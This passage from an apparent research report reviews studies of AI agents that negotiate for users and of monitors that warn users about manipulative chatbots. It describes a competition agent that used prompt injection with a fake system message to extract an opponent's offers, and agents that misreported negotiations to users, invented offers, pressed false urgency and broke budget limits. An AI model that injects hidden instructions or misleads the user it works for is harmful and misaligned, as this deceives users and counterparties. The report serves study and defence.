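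The most recent study, *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pairs of agents traded two resources after learning either how the other agent ranked them or exactly how much it valued each one. When given exact values, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 made more offers that increased their own gain but reduced the pair's total gain. GPT-6 Sol's pairs captured 97.7% of the possible gains when they knew only the rankings, but 90.8% when they knew the exact values. Claude Sonnet 5's pairs did better with exact values, improving from 72.1% to 85.6%.

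Some strong models therefore try to exploit what they know, unlike the accommodating sellers in the car experiment. It is less clear whether this would help an advocate, because Erdogan and colleagues gave both sides the same kind of information. An advocate that knew more than the seller might gain by exploiting that knowledge, or it might lose deals by demanding too much.

### What an outsider can learn about a company's AI

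A real seller will not reveal its priorities. The advocate could probe the seller's AI by requesting the same item in many separate sessions and changing one detail each time, such as its opening offer. Researchers use similar paired tests to detect personalized prices. *NegotiationGym* (2025) shows that agents can get better results by learning from past negotiations. After each negotiation, a coaching program analyzed the transcript and the result and added advice to an agent's instructions. Buyers did best when only they had a coach, and the results were more even when both sides had one.

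Most customers negotiate their internet bill too rarely to learn much this way, but a company that runs many advocates could combine their experience. The seller could also recognize the probes, vary its replies at random or update its system. Unlimited probing would show the advocate how often the seller's AI concedes early, but still not the limit behind each concession, so the advocate could only estimate probabilities like the 0.8 and 0.2 in the example above.

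Published documentation takes less effort to use. A returns policy or a price-matching promise may reveal what a seller's AI is allowed to grant. A developer's documentation may describe how the underlying model usually behaves, but not the instructions, discount limits or extra training that a particular company adds. These additions can matter a great deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. How patient each agent was told to be accounted for 90% of the variation that their design could explain in how the two sides split the gains. Both sides knew these patience settings in the experiment, but a real seller could keep its own secret.

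Disclosure rules could require companies to reveal that an AI is negotiating, who supplied it and what its goal is. The credentials that Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar propose for agents would cover some of this. But disclosing the goal would tell the advocate little, since almost any seller wants to maximize profit, and a company could change its AI's instructions the day after a disclosure. A duty to reveal the lowest price the seller would accept would be more useful to the advocate, but it would give companies a reason to set a higher minimum.

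The advocate might also know which model the seller uses. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) found that models had persistent "strategic fingerprints" in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses to cooperate with or betray the other. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when it hurt their scores.

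Such fingerprints are only a rough guide to a particular seller. When both sides of Liang and Xu's negotiations used the same model, buyers received on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models, though the Qwen figure ranged from 53% to 91% depending on the version. The buyer's share also depended on how the agents communicated. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, it rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when they could exchange only numbers. The advocate could use the model's name to set a prior, but should be ready to abandon it once the seller starts making offers.

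### When both sides run on the same model

If the advocate and the seller's AI share a base model, the advocate could run a copy of it in the seller's role to see how it responds to different offers. The seller could do the same to the advocate, so the two abilities might cancel out. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) reports a direct comparison in which sharing a model made almost no difference. As a seller, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.518 against a buyer using the same model and 0.513 against a buyer using another. A second model, Terra, scored 0.503 against the same model and 0.504 against another. The agents were not told to simulate each other, so the comparison does not test what an advocate could gain by trying.

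An advocate that runs on the same model as the seller's AI won't necessarily get an even split, as Liang and Xu's buyer shares show. A model can bargain better in one role than in the other, and an advocate is always the buyer.

Two agents built on the same base model may also have been trained differently afterwards. *Learning to Sell* (2026) describes a seller trained against buyers built on the same Qwen3 model, while the buyers stayed fixed. An advocate that used the original model to simulate this seller would be predicting how it behaved before that training. A company could use this method to train its seller against the public models behind popular advocates, while keeping the trained seller private.

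## What happens when AI agents bargain with each other

A user gains only from the deal their advocate makes, however well it reads the seller's AI. Researchers have measured such deals by having AI agents bargain with each other, mostly in simulations and in one case over people's real belongings. They varied the agents' models or instructions and recorded how the price changed.

### One negotiation from instruction to settlement

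Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude models traded on behalf of the company's employees. One employee, Rowan, wanted a bicycle. Claude interviewed Rowan about what to buy and sell, at what prices, and how the agent should negotiate. Rowan asked for the agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Rowan's answers became the agent's instructions.

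Rowan's agent then posted that it was looking for any kind of bike and could spend up to $100, each participant's entire budget. An agent for Celine, a colleague, asked around $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repair. Rowan's agent mentioned the tires and the latch and offered $55. Celine's agent suggested $65, and Rowan's accepted.

The final price was halfway between the first two offers. If Rowan's agent had opened at $45 and Celine's had again split the difference, the bike would have cost $60. Rowan's agent also announced its budget before anyone named a price, and a less friendly seller could have used that against it.

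### Where agents go wrong

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested for failures more systematically by simulating sales of electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents were given the retail price. The buyer's agent also had its budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer made the first offer, and the two took turns for up to 30 rounds. After each round, another model extracted the latest price and judged whether the buyer had accepted the offer, rejected it or continued negotiating. Nine models played both roles with 50 products and five budgets, which ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

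At the lowest budget, no price suits both sides, so an agent that follows its instructions has to walk away, but some bought anyway. Across all budgets, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its limit in 11.8% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. The rate was 2.7% for OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest bargainers in the test, and 0.4% for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The agents that get good prices are therefore not always the best at staying within budget. These models are old, but the problem persisted in Liu's 2026 tests, where agents closed deals that broke a limit the user had just tightened.

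When buyer agents had a budget 20% above the retail price, some paid more than retail. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then quoted a price near that budget, and the buyer accepted.

Agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. The experiment's design explains part of this gap, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can buy only at a discount. Even so, a user who sets a high limit as a precaution may get an agent that bargains less hard. Giving the agent a separate target price might help, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

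In some negotiations, buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated a firm minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out. Qwen2.5-7B did this most, especially on low budgets. Such a deadlock wastes computing time, and the user could miss out on a product if another customer buys it in the meantime.

Agents can also fix on a number regardless of how strong their position is. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people who had negotiated over the same house. The asking price was $240,000. The buyer privately valued the house at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000, so any price between those figures would suit both. People settled at a median of $230,000. Each model bargained with a copy of itself 100 times, and their median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500.

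Those prices favour the buyer, but they may owe more to the models' tendency to settle at one end of the range than to skill. The researchers also varied the time pressure on each side and how good its alternatives were. A buyer who can easily buy another house should get a better price than one who can't. With GPT-4.1-nano, however, the median price was $235,000, the most the buyer would pay, whether the buyer's position was strong or weak. With GPT-4o-mini, it was $225,000 in both cases, which is a good price for the buyer.

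In the first experiment, o4-mini also invented an alternative offer in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people. An advocate that does this without its user's knowledge could embarrass them or expose them to a claim of misrepresentation.

### A market with real belongings

Anthropic ran Project Deal in December 2025 with 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office and published the results in April 2026. Each volunteer had $100, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and after that nobody could intervene. The office's chat system picked agents at random, and each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal.

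Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same employees and goods. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only the deals from one all-Opus version were honored. Agents in that version made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

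The two mixed markets show how much difference the stronger model made. Because models were assigned at random, Anthropic could compare the same person's results with each model. It also compared sale prices for the same item across all four markets.

| Measure | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
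| Price received as a seller | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. The effects on prices and on the number of deals are statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and the other two are not. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so the buyer's saving of $2.45 is about a fifth of the median or an eighth of the mean.

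Individual items show larger gaps. An Opus agent sold Celine's folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, and Haiku sold it for $35. Opus asked for $60 and let several buyers bid the price up, whereas Haiku asked for $40 and came down.

Anthropic reports that Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, while Opus buyers paid Opus sellers $18.63. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 in the table. The two averages cover different items, so the larger difference may partly reflect what Haiku agents bought, and the table's comparison of identical items is the better guide. Anthropic acknowledges that even this comparison could overstate the effect on bargaining if Opus agents were better at finding promising trading partners.

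### Whether participants noticed

The participants rated each deal's fairness on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents. These averages don't by themselves show that individual deals were fair, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average near 4.

Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four markets without telling them which models had acted for them. Of the 28 participants who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.345).

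Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. With only 28 people, the ranking could easily have missed a modest preference for Opus. But the conclusion is plausible, because in a normal sale a participant who sold a ruby for $35 could not have known that another agent would have got $65, and an advocate's user would be in the same position.

Satisfaction was high, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. Some results were odd. One agent bought its user the same model of snowboard he already owned, which Anthropic saw as a surprisingly accurate guess at his taste, given how little the agent knew. Another agent, arranging for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog, made up a story about having just moved into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person chatting online.

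### Aggressive instructions in Project Deal

Some participants asked for an aggressive negotiator and others for a friendly one. Sellers who asked for an aggressive one got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid.

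This result may not generalize, because the agents all traded among colleagues, and one participant told Claude that it mattered to be seen as nice. The study could also have missed a small effect, since it included only 69 people and only some of them wanted an aggressive agent.

The friendly setting limits the other findings as well. The participants were volunteers who worked for an AI company, the sums were small, and nobody had designed an agent to exploit the others. Anthropic says agents would face very different incentives among corporations. A retailer that negotiates with thousands of customers a day would have more reason to look for weaknesses in their agents than an employee selling a spare bicycle would. Anthropic also tested only its own models, which it has an interest in selling.

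### What a stronger model is worth in other tests

After finding a capability gap in their simulated sales, Zhu and colleagues estimated its cost by comparing DeepSeek-R1, their strong model, with three weaker ones. They used only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from retail price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
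| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

Buyers with a weaker model paid up to about 2% more, while sellers with a weaker model received 7% to 14% less. The average payment was about $1.4 million because the products included real estate. A few expensive properties therefore dominate these results, and the percentages may not apply to smaller transactions such as buying headphones or negotiating an internet bill.

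The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's model did throughout the experiment. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. This puts advocates at a disadvantage, because the company chooses the seller's model and the customer can improve only the buyer's side.

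Project Deal found nearly equal effects for buyers and sellers. This may differ from Zhu and colleagues' result because they gave only the seller the wholesale cost, which showed how far the price could fall. A seller's agent could lose a lot by using this information badly. In Project Deal, both sides were private people trading used goods that had no official price.

Zhu and colleagues also tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, and the larger models got better deals as both buyer and seller. Shah and colleagues state that better models do not negotiate better, but their evidence is thin because all four of their models were small and each bargained only with itself. When a model bargains with itself, equal improvements as buyer and seller can cancel out and leave the price unchanged.

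### Tactics that worked

Michelle Vaccaro of MIT and her colleagues tested negotiating tactics by holding a competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Entrants wrote prompts for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Some negotiations were simple sales, and others covered several issues at once. The rankings took into account how much value an agent claimed for itself and how satisfied the opposing agents were afterwards.

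Warm agents, which were friendly and showed empathy, tended to do better on all the main measures. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, but their long conversations often ended without a deal. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) gives two examples. An agent called The Art of the Deal had instructions to care only about winning, and its opponents walked away so often that it struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0 had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get everything it could from the deal. It did well at both reaching agreements and claiming value.

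The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each of its nearly 400 negotiations by working out its goals, how important each issue was and when it would walk away, as its prompt required. *Advancing AI Negotiations* describes this kind of preparation in more detail. The agent that earned the most points in multi-issue negotiations also considered what its opponent might want, compared several strategies and kept its reasoning hidden. Its opponents reported the second-highest satisfaction in the competition, so its gains did not come only at their expense.

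Another agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for an AI in text it reads. It sent its opponent what looked like a system message, asking for three offers, from the opening one to the best and final one, and promising that the answers would stay private. Inject+Voss then read the answers, and whenever the opponent proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?"

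Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but opponents rated it in the bottom 12%, which lowered its ranking. A seller that expects no repeat business may not care about such ratings, so an advocate needs protection against this tactic even though the competition's scoring penalized it. One defense would be the separate filters for private data and incoming messages that Abdelnabi and colleagues built.

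These results are correlational, so they do not prove that warmth caused success. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other respects. Every negotiation was a single encounter, whereas a customer may deal with the same internet provider for years.

### Model strength or instructions

Project Deal suggests that the choice of model matters and that the user's instructions hardly do. *Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, found nearly the reverse. Participants wrote a strategy for an AI agent that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry, once as the buyer and once as the seller. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, leaving $4,000 to divide. Participants could simulate as many negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions, and earned a bonus based on the result.

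Everyone who wrote instructions for the agents had the same goal, but the results varied widely, with clusters at no gain and at an even split. Numerical representations of the instructions' text explained 63% of the variation, and the writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%. When the researchers tried better models, there was "not much of a difference."

*Agentic Interactions* (2026), the paper on this experiment, adds that results were at least as unequal as when people negotiated for themselves. People's gender and personality helped predict how well their agents did, although the agents had no information about either. Imas and colleagues call the ability to write effective instructions "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

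Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is in some tension with this work. The studies varied different kinds of instructions, which may explain part of the difference. In Project Deal, the agents' instructions came from a short interview, and Anthropic analyzed only whether a participant wanted their agent to be aggressive. Imas's participants wrote whole strategies and could revise them after seeing the results. Telling a model to "negotiate hard" may add little to what it would do anyway, while a rule about when to walk away could change many outcomes. NegoMate's success fits this explanation, as does Liang and Xu's finding that the patience written into agents' instructions strongly affected how they split the gains.

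The size of the capability gap between models probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 is far more capable than GPT-3.5, and Opus 4.5 was clearly ahead of Haiku 4.5. Two models that can both follow a sound strategy may negotiate more similar prices. If so, a company that supplies advocates could help its users considerably by writing the strategy for them, because they would then need neither machine fluency nor the most expensive model.

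### Newer models and the user's part in the deal

Models have improved since these experiments. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, from October 2026, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. Its 11,200 runs show what happens when an agent can consult its user during the negotiation, which Project Deal did not allow. Both sides of each negotiation used the same model, so the runs cannot show how much a weaker model disadvantages its user today.

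Agents that worked with a user, played by another AI, earned 13.7% more on average than agents that received the same preferences in writing and then acted alone. They made more offers and conceded in smaller steps. The gain was 35.8% in a simple sale and 12.4% in the sale of a bicycle, but 1.4% in the sale of a car. The gain disappeared when the user answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you." When the user gave guidance only at the start, about half the gain remained.

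Consulting users also gave agents a chance to mislead them. In 14.3% of runs, the agent misreported the negotiation, claimed to have done something it had not, or pressed the user with false urgency. One agent urged its user to accept a price, saying the seller would not go lower, though the seller had never said so. The rate was 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 16.3% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The transcripts were judged by another GPT-5.6 model, which may have been more lenient toward its own family. Agents that misled users did not get better prices, so a good price does not show that the agent reported honestly.

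Agents also became less accurate about what their users wanted. They presented a flexible preference as a firm demand in 17.4% of runs with a user, up from 2.9% without one. In one case, the user had described a figure as a target and warned the agent not to turn it into a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable." A user who would rather pay a little more than lose the deal could lose it this way.

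All these studies examine individual deals, mostly between two agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) instead simulates a whole market, where shoppers' agents deal with the agents of competing businesses. Outside the laboratory, companies have started with their own purchases. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers at scale, according to MIT Sloan. That experience could help them design the AI that a customer's advocate will deal with.

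## Warning users when another AI is persuading them

When two agents bargain, the user doesn't hear the sales talk. But people will still talk to sellers' AIs themselves, for example to ask a shop's chatbot which laptop to buy. An advocate can read along and privately warn the user if it judges that the seller's AI is manipulating them, while leaving the conversation and the decision to the user.

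Three research teams tested versions of this idea in 2026, with 758 people in total. All three found that warnings reduced a persuading AI's influence in at least some set-ups. One team also found that a monitor's comments on honest advice can lead people to abandon good decisions.

### How a monitor works

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) calls the monitoring model a warden. After each message from the other AI, the warden reads the conversation so far and either writes the user a private note or stays silent. The user then replies. The warden can't block or edit messages, and it doesn't see the other AI's private reasoning.

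The warden is an ordinary language model with written instructions. It should step in when it detects false urgency, attempts to make the user feel guilty, suspicious claims, or pressure that increases after the user resists. It should stay silent when a request is routine, the user is coping well, or the risk is only speculative. Each note rates the risk as medium or high, explains the problem in two or three sentences, and recommends one action.

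In one test, a coding assistant helping to build a simple website requested access to the user's entire home directory. The warden pointed out that this would expose all the personal files stored there and that the project did not need such access.

### Manipulation and honest argument

A monitor needs a way to tell manipulation from ordinary persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its goal, and lets the person weigh the evidence. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

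They also separate process harm from outcome harm. A manipulation attempt does process harm even if it fails, because it disregards the person's right to decide for themselves. It does outcome harm only if the person changes their mind or behaviour in a way that is bad for them.

Suppose the shop's chatbot says that a cheaper laptop has too little memory for video editing. If this is true and the user edits videos, it is good advice, even though the shop earns more from the expensive model. Telling the user that only two laptops are left would also be useful if it were true, but it is deceptive if the warehouse is full.

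A monitor that reads only the conversation cannot tell which is the case. An advocate could check the shop's stock or a rival's price, but none of the three teams gave its monitor a way to look up facts.

Selective truth is even harder to judge. A shop's chatbot might list every strength of a laptop but leave out its poor battery life. Whether this counts as manipulation depends partly on intent, which is not visible in a transcript. It also depends partly on what the customer expects, and most customers know that a shop praises its own products.

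People disagree about such cases too. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students read dialogues and judged whether each contained manipulation. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.429, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to classify but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence.

Similarly, in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from a manipulative AI, and their agreement on a comparable scale was between 0.352 and 0.486. When a language model did the same task, its agreement with them was very low, between 0.010 and 0.106.

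Narrower categories and clearer examples help. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), two researchers reached 0.78 when they looked for five defined patterns that the team had built into the conversations. A real seller's AI would not follow the monitor designers' list.

A monitor that rates risk by counting manipulative cues could give its strongest warnings in conversations that have little effect on the user, even if it detects every cue. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on public policy, finance and health. How often the AI used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

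### What the warden prevented

Wachowiak and colleagues tested their warden with 120 people, only some of whom had its help. Each person made four decisions while talking to an AI, which had a hidden goal in two of the conversations and gave honest help in the other two. The persuading model was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The persuading AI got its target decision 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

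| Decision | Hidden goal | Drop in success with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an investment fund | A worse fund with a high broker fee | 45 points |
| Giving a coding assistant access to files | Access to the whole home directory | 39 points |
| Choosing a strategy to pitch to a board | The bolder strategy, despite worse prospects | 38 points |
| Hiring one of two candidates | The weaker candidate | 19 points |

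The investment case is the closest to shopping, since the AI broker recommended the product that paid the broker best. The drop in the hiring case was not statistically significant (p was just under 0.1), so it could be due to chance. Hiring may also have been harder for the warden to advise on, because there is no calculation that shows which of two candidates with different strengths is better. An investor can calculate which fund has the highest expected return, and in one conversation the warden told the participant to stick to that calculation.

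Giving the persuading AI information about its target's personality and knowledge made no significant difference in any scenario. The effect ranged from 18.8 points worse in hiring to 20.1 points better in the board pitch, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect. A leaked spending limit also differs from a personality profile, because a seller can use the limit to set the price without persuading anyone.

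### What the warden cost

The warden also commented on honest assistants. When the assistant was honest, participants with a warden were on average 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision, such as hiring the stronger candidate.

The losses were greatest in hiring and investment. When an honest assistant discussed a candidate's weaknesses, the warden too often treated this as steering. In one case it objected that the assistant had raised doubts about the participant's choice right after hearing it, which a good adviser should do if the choice is poor. In the investment task, the warden reinforced some participants' existing desire to avoid the worst possible result and described the assistant's focus on the best average return as possibly manipulative.

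Some of the measured downside may not be a real loss. In the file task, participants with a warden were less willing to give an honest assistant access to a folder, but they usually offered to upload the specific files instead. In the board pitch, the warden moved people toward the better choice even when the assistant was honest.

### Simulations with weaker monitors

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a language model took the user's place. The simulations covered 14 situations, including one where a sales representative tried to sell a $1,200 subscription to a charity that needed only the $700 version. In the main comparison, a warden cut the persuading AI's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. It also reduced good outcomes with honest agents by 14.8 points, a larger drop than in the human study.

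The warden helped even when it was weaker than the AI it watched. In each family of models, the strongest model did the persuading and the weakest played the user. A warden no stronger than the simulated user cut the persuading AI's success to 13.5%, and one as strong as the persuading AI cut it to 10.8%. Spotting a pressure tactic seems easier than using it well, or at least easier than resisting it mid-conversation. This matters for advocates because a company may be able to afford a better model than its customers can.

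The persuading AI's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could send only a fixed notice of risk. Telling the simulated user to be skeptical also helped, though several wardens helped more.

These results are a rough guide to how people would behave. The simulated users followed the warden's advice about agents that were trying to persuade them far more closely than human participants did, and no single model predicted human decisions well. The simulations may be a better guide to how an advocate would behave when dealing with a seller on its own, since a warden could monitor that conversation too.

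### Warnings during a conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared ways of warning people. AI Watchdog is an animated dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when it detects one of five patterns: flattery, favouritism toward a brand, claims to have human feelings or memories, unrequested topics added to an answer, and harmful advice. It names the suspected pattern and prompts the user to reconsider, without telling them what to choose.

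The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to five groups of 30. Everyone planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used each pattern once per task. After each use, participants chose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion. They could also flag any message that seemed manipulative.

| Group | Steered suggestions followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
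|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing plus a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Immediate warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Immediate warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the group with dismissable warnings differed significantly from the group without help. The effect was clearest in a choice between two hotels, where the chatbot favoured the one with the higher price and lower ratings. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable warnings.

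The researchers had expected the required reply to work best, because making people stop and think had reduced overreliance on AI in earlier studies of single decisions. They suggest that writing a reply may have taken attention people needed to examine the chatbot's message, or may have led some people to justify a choice they had already made. They tested neither explanation. The differences between the two kinds of immediate warning, and between dismissable warnings and the briefings, could be due to chance.

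The main measure has another weakness. Following a suggestion is not always a mistake, because a chatbot can flatter someone and then recommend a good museum. The measure covers only steered choices, so it does not show whether the warnings also put people off good suggestions elsewhere in the conversation.

### Resisting without recognizing

Dismissable warnings changed what participants chose but did not measurably change how much manipulation they noticed. In all five groups, the median participant flagged none of the manipulative messages, and 80% of participants never flagged one. People who got dismissable warnings also reported no more awareness of manipulation afterwards than people without help.

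A warning might have this effect by interrupting a habit. Someone about to accept the recommended hotel hears a bark, looks at the other hotel and sees that it is cheaper and better rated. They don't have to conclude that the chatbot manipulated them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues likewise hypothesise that a quick cue can shift behaviour without much deliberation.

The flagging result may also reflect how the study measured recognition. Participants got no reward for the effort of flagging a message, and they had little reason to flag one if their screen already showed a warning about it. With 30 people per group, the study could also have been too small to detect a modest rise in awareness.

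People also commonly notice persuasion and still go along with it. Participants flagged claims to human feelings or memories more often than any other pattern, in 14.0% of cases, but still followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them. People who scored better on a test of spotting false news flagged more messages, yet they were about as likely as others to follow the chatbot's suggestions. In earlier experiments on AI shopping assistants that steer people toward particular products, many who noticed the steering still picked the promoted option.

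An advocate's designers should therefore measure what users decide, as well as whether they can identify a trick. Users could learn the names of all five patterns in a training course on manipulation and still book the worse hotel.

### Showing users the tactic and the motive

Smith and colleagues tested fuller explanations with an interface called DISARM. They asked 488 people to discuss a topic, such as managing money, with an AI that was secretly steering them toward a harmful view. Participants rated a belief about the topic from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, ratings moved 15.3 points toward the AI's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it.

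After the AI's third reply, DISARM warned users that the chatbot could be manipulative and gave them a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could click the reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might affect them and what hidden motive it might serve. A summary showed a running count for the whole conversation.

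Unlike users of AI Watchdog, people with DISARM became more suspicious. They rated the advice as more biased (5.55 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.30) and the AI as less ethical and reliable. Their intention to act on the advice also fell, but by less than their opinion of the AI's ethics. Even with DISARM, 40.5% of users' messages continued the conversation without resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives.

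The result probably overstates what an advocate could achieve today. The researchers had the AI plan its tactic before each reply, and DISARM's interface displayed that plan rather than detecting manipulation itself. No seller would give an advocate such access, and the classifier the team built to detect tactics from the text alone failed, as described above.

Everyone in the study talked to a manipulative AI, so the opening notice was always right. A fixed label reading "this chatbot may be manipulating you" would have been equally accurate, and the study can't separate the effect of such a notice from that of the detailed explanations. It also doesn't show how much good advice people would reject if DISARM appeared beside an honest assistant.

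### When warnings do more good than harm

The warden study is the only one of the three that measured both benefits and false alarms with human participants, which makes a rough calculation possible. Let q be the share of a user's conversations in which the AI is manipulative. In those conversations, the warden lowers the rate of bad outcomes by 35.0 percentage points. In the remaining share, 1 − q, it lowers the rate of good outcomes by 8.6 points. If a bad outcome prevented is worth as much as a good outcome lost, the warden breaks even when:

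35.0q = 8.6(1 − q)

Solving for q gives 8.6 / 43.6, so the warden does more good than harm only if more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative.

| Manipulative conversations out of 100 | Bad outcomes prevented | Good outcomes lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 8.2 | −6.4 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 6.9 | +0.1 |
| 50 | 17.5 | 4.3 | +13.2 |

Falling for manipulation and missing a good outcome are rarely equally harmful. If the first is k times as harmful as the second, the break-even share becomes 8.6 / (35.0k + 8.6), which is about 5% when k = 5. A user might lose thousands of dollars in a bad investment but only a little time by double-checking an honest broker. When the user is buying headphones, the two mistakes may do about the same harm.

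The 8.6-point loss is uncertain because the study included only 240 conversations with honest assistants. With equal stakes, the break-even share would be about 10% if the true loss were 4 points and 30% if it were 15 points. Based on the simulation figures, the break-even share is about 40%.

Nobody knows the value of q for conversations with sellers' AIs. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite DarkBench, a benchmark that found dark patterns in roughly half of its test conversations with 14 models. But DarkBench counts flattery and claims to have human feelings, which are milder than a hidden goal to sell the user the wrong fund. The value of q also varies with the setting, so an advocate could keep the warden on when the user talks to a broker that earns a commission, and off when they ask a library's chatbot about opening hours.

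Fewer false alarms would help in every setting. In the simulations, the warden sent more than twice as many high-risk notes about persuading agents as about honest ones, but medium-risk notes were more common with honest agents. Showing users only the high-risk notes might prevent many false alarms, though Wachowiak and colleagues did not test this. Users would also miss warnings about some real manipulation.

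### Warnings that users stop noticing

False alarms also make users pay less attention to warnings. Suppose a monitor warns the user in 90% of manipulative conversations and 30% of honest ones. In 100 conversations, 10 of them manipulative, it will issue 9 correct warnings and 27 false ones. A user who finds that three out of four warnings are wrong will soon start to dismiss them all.

AI Watchdog performed better, but the conversations it was tested on contained far more manipulation than most people are likely to encounter. In the group with dismissable warnings, it gave each person about 13 warnings over 28 messages, about 4 of them on messages where the researchers had planned no manipulation. It missed only about one of the ten planned instances.

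Even accurate warnings lose their effect with repetition, a process psychologists call habituation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people paid less attention to a warning each time they saw it, although changing its appearance slowed the decline. People were also more likely to ignore a message that interrupted a task.

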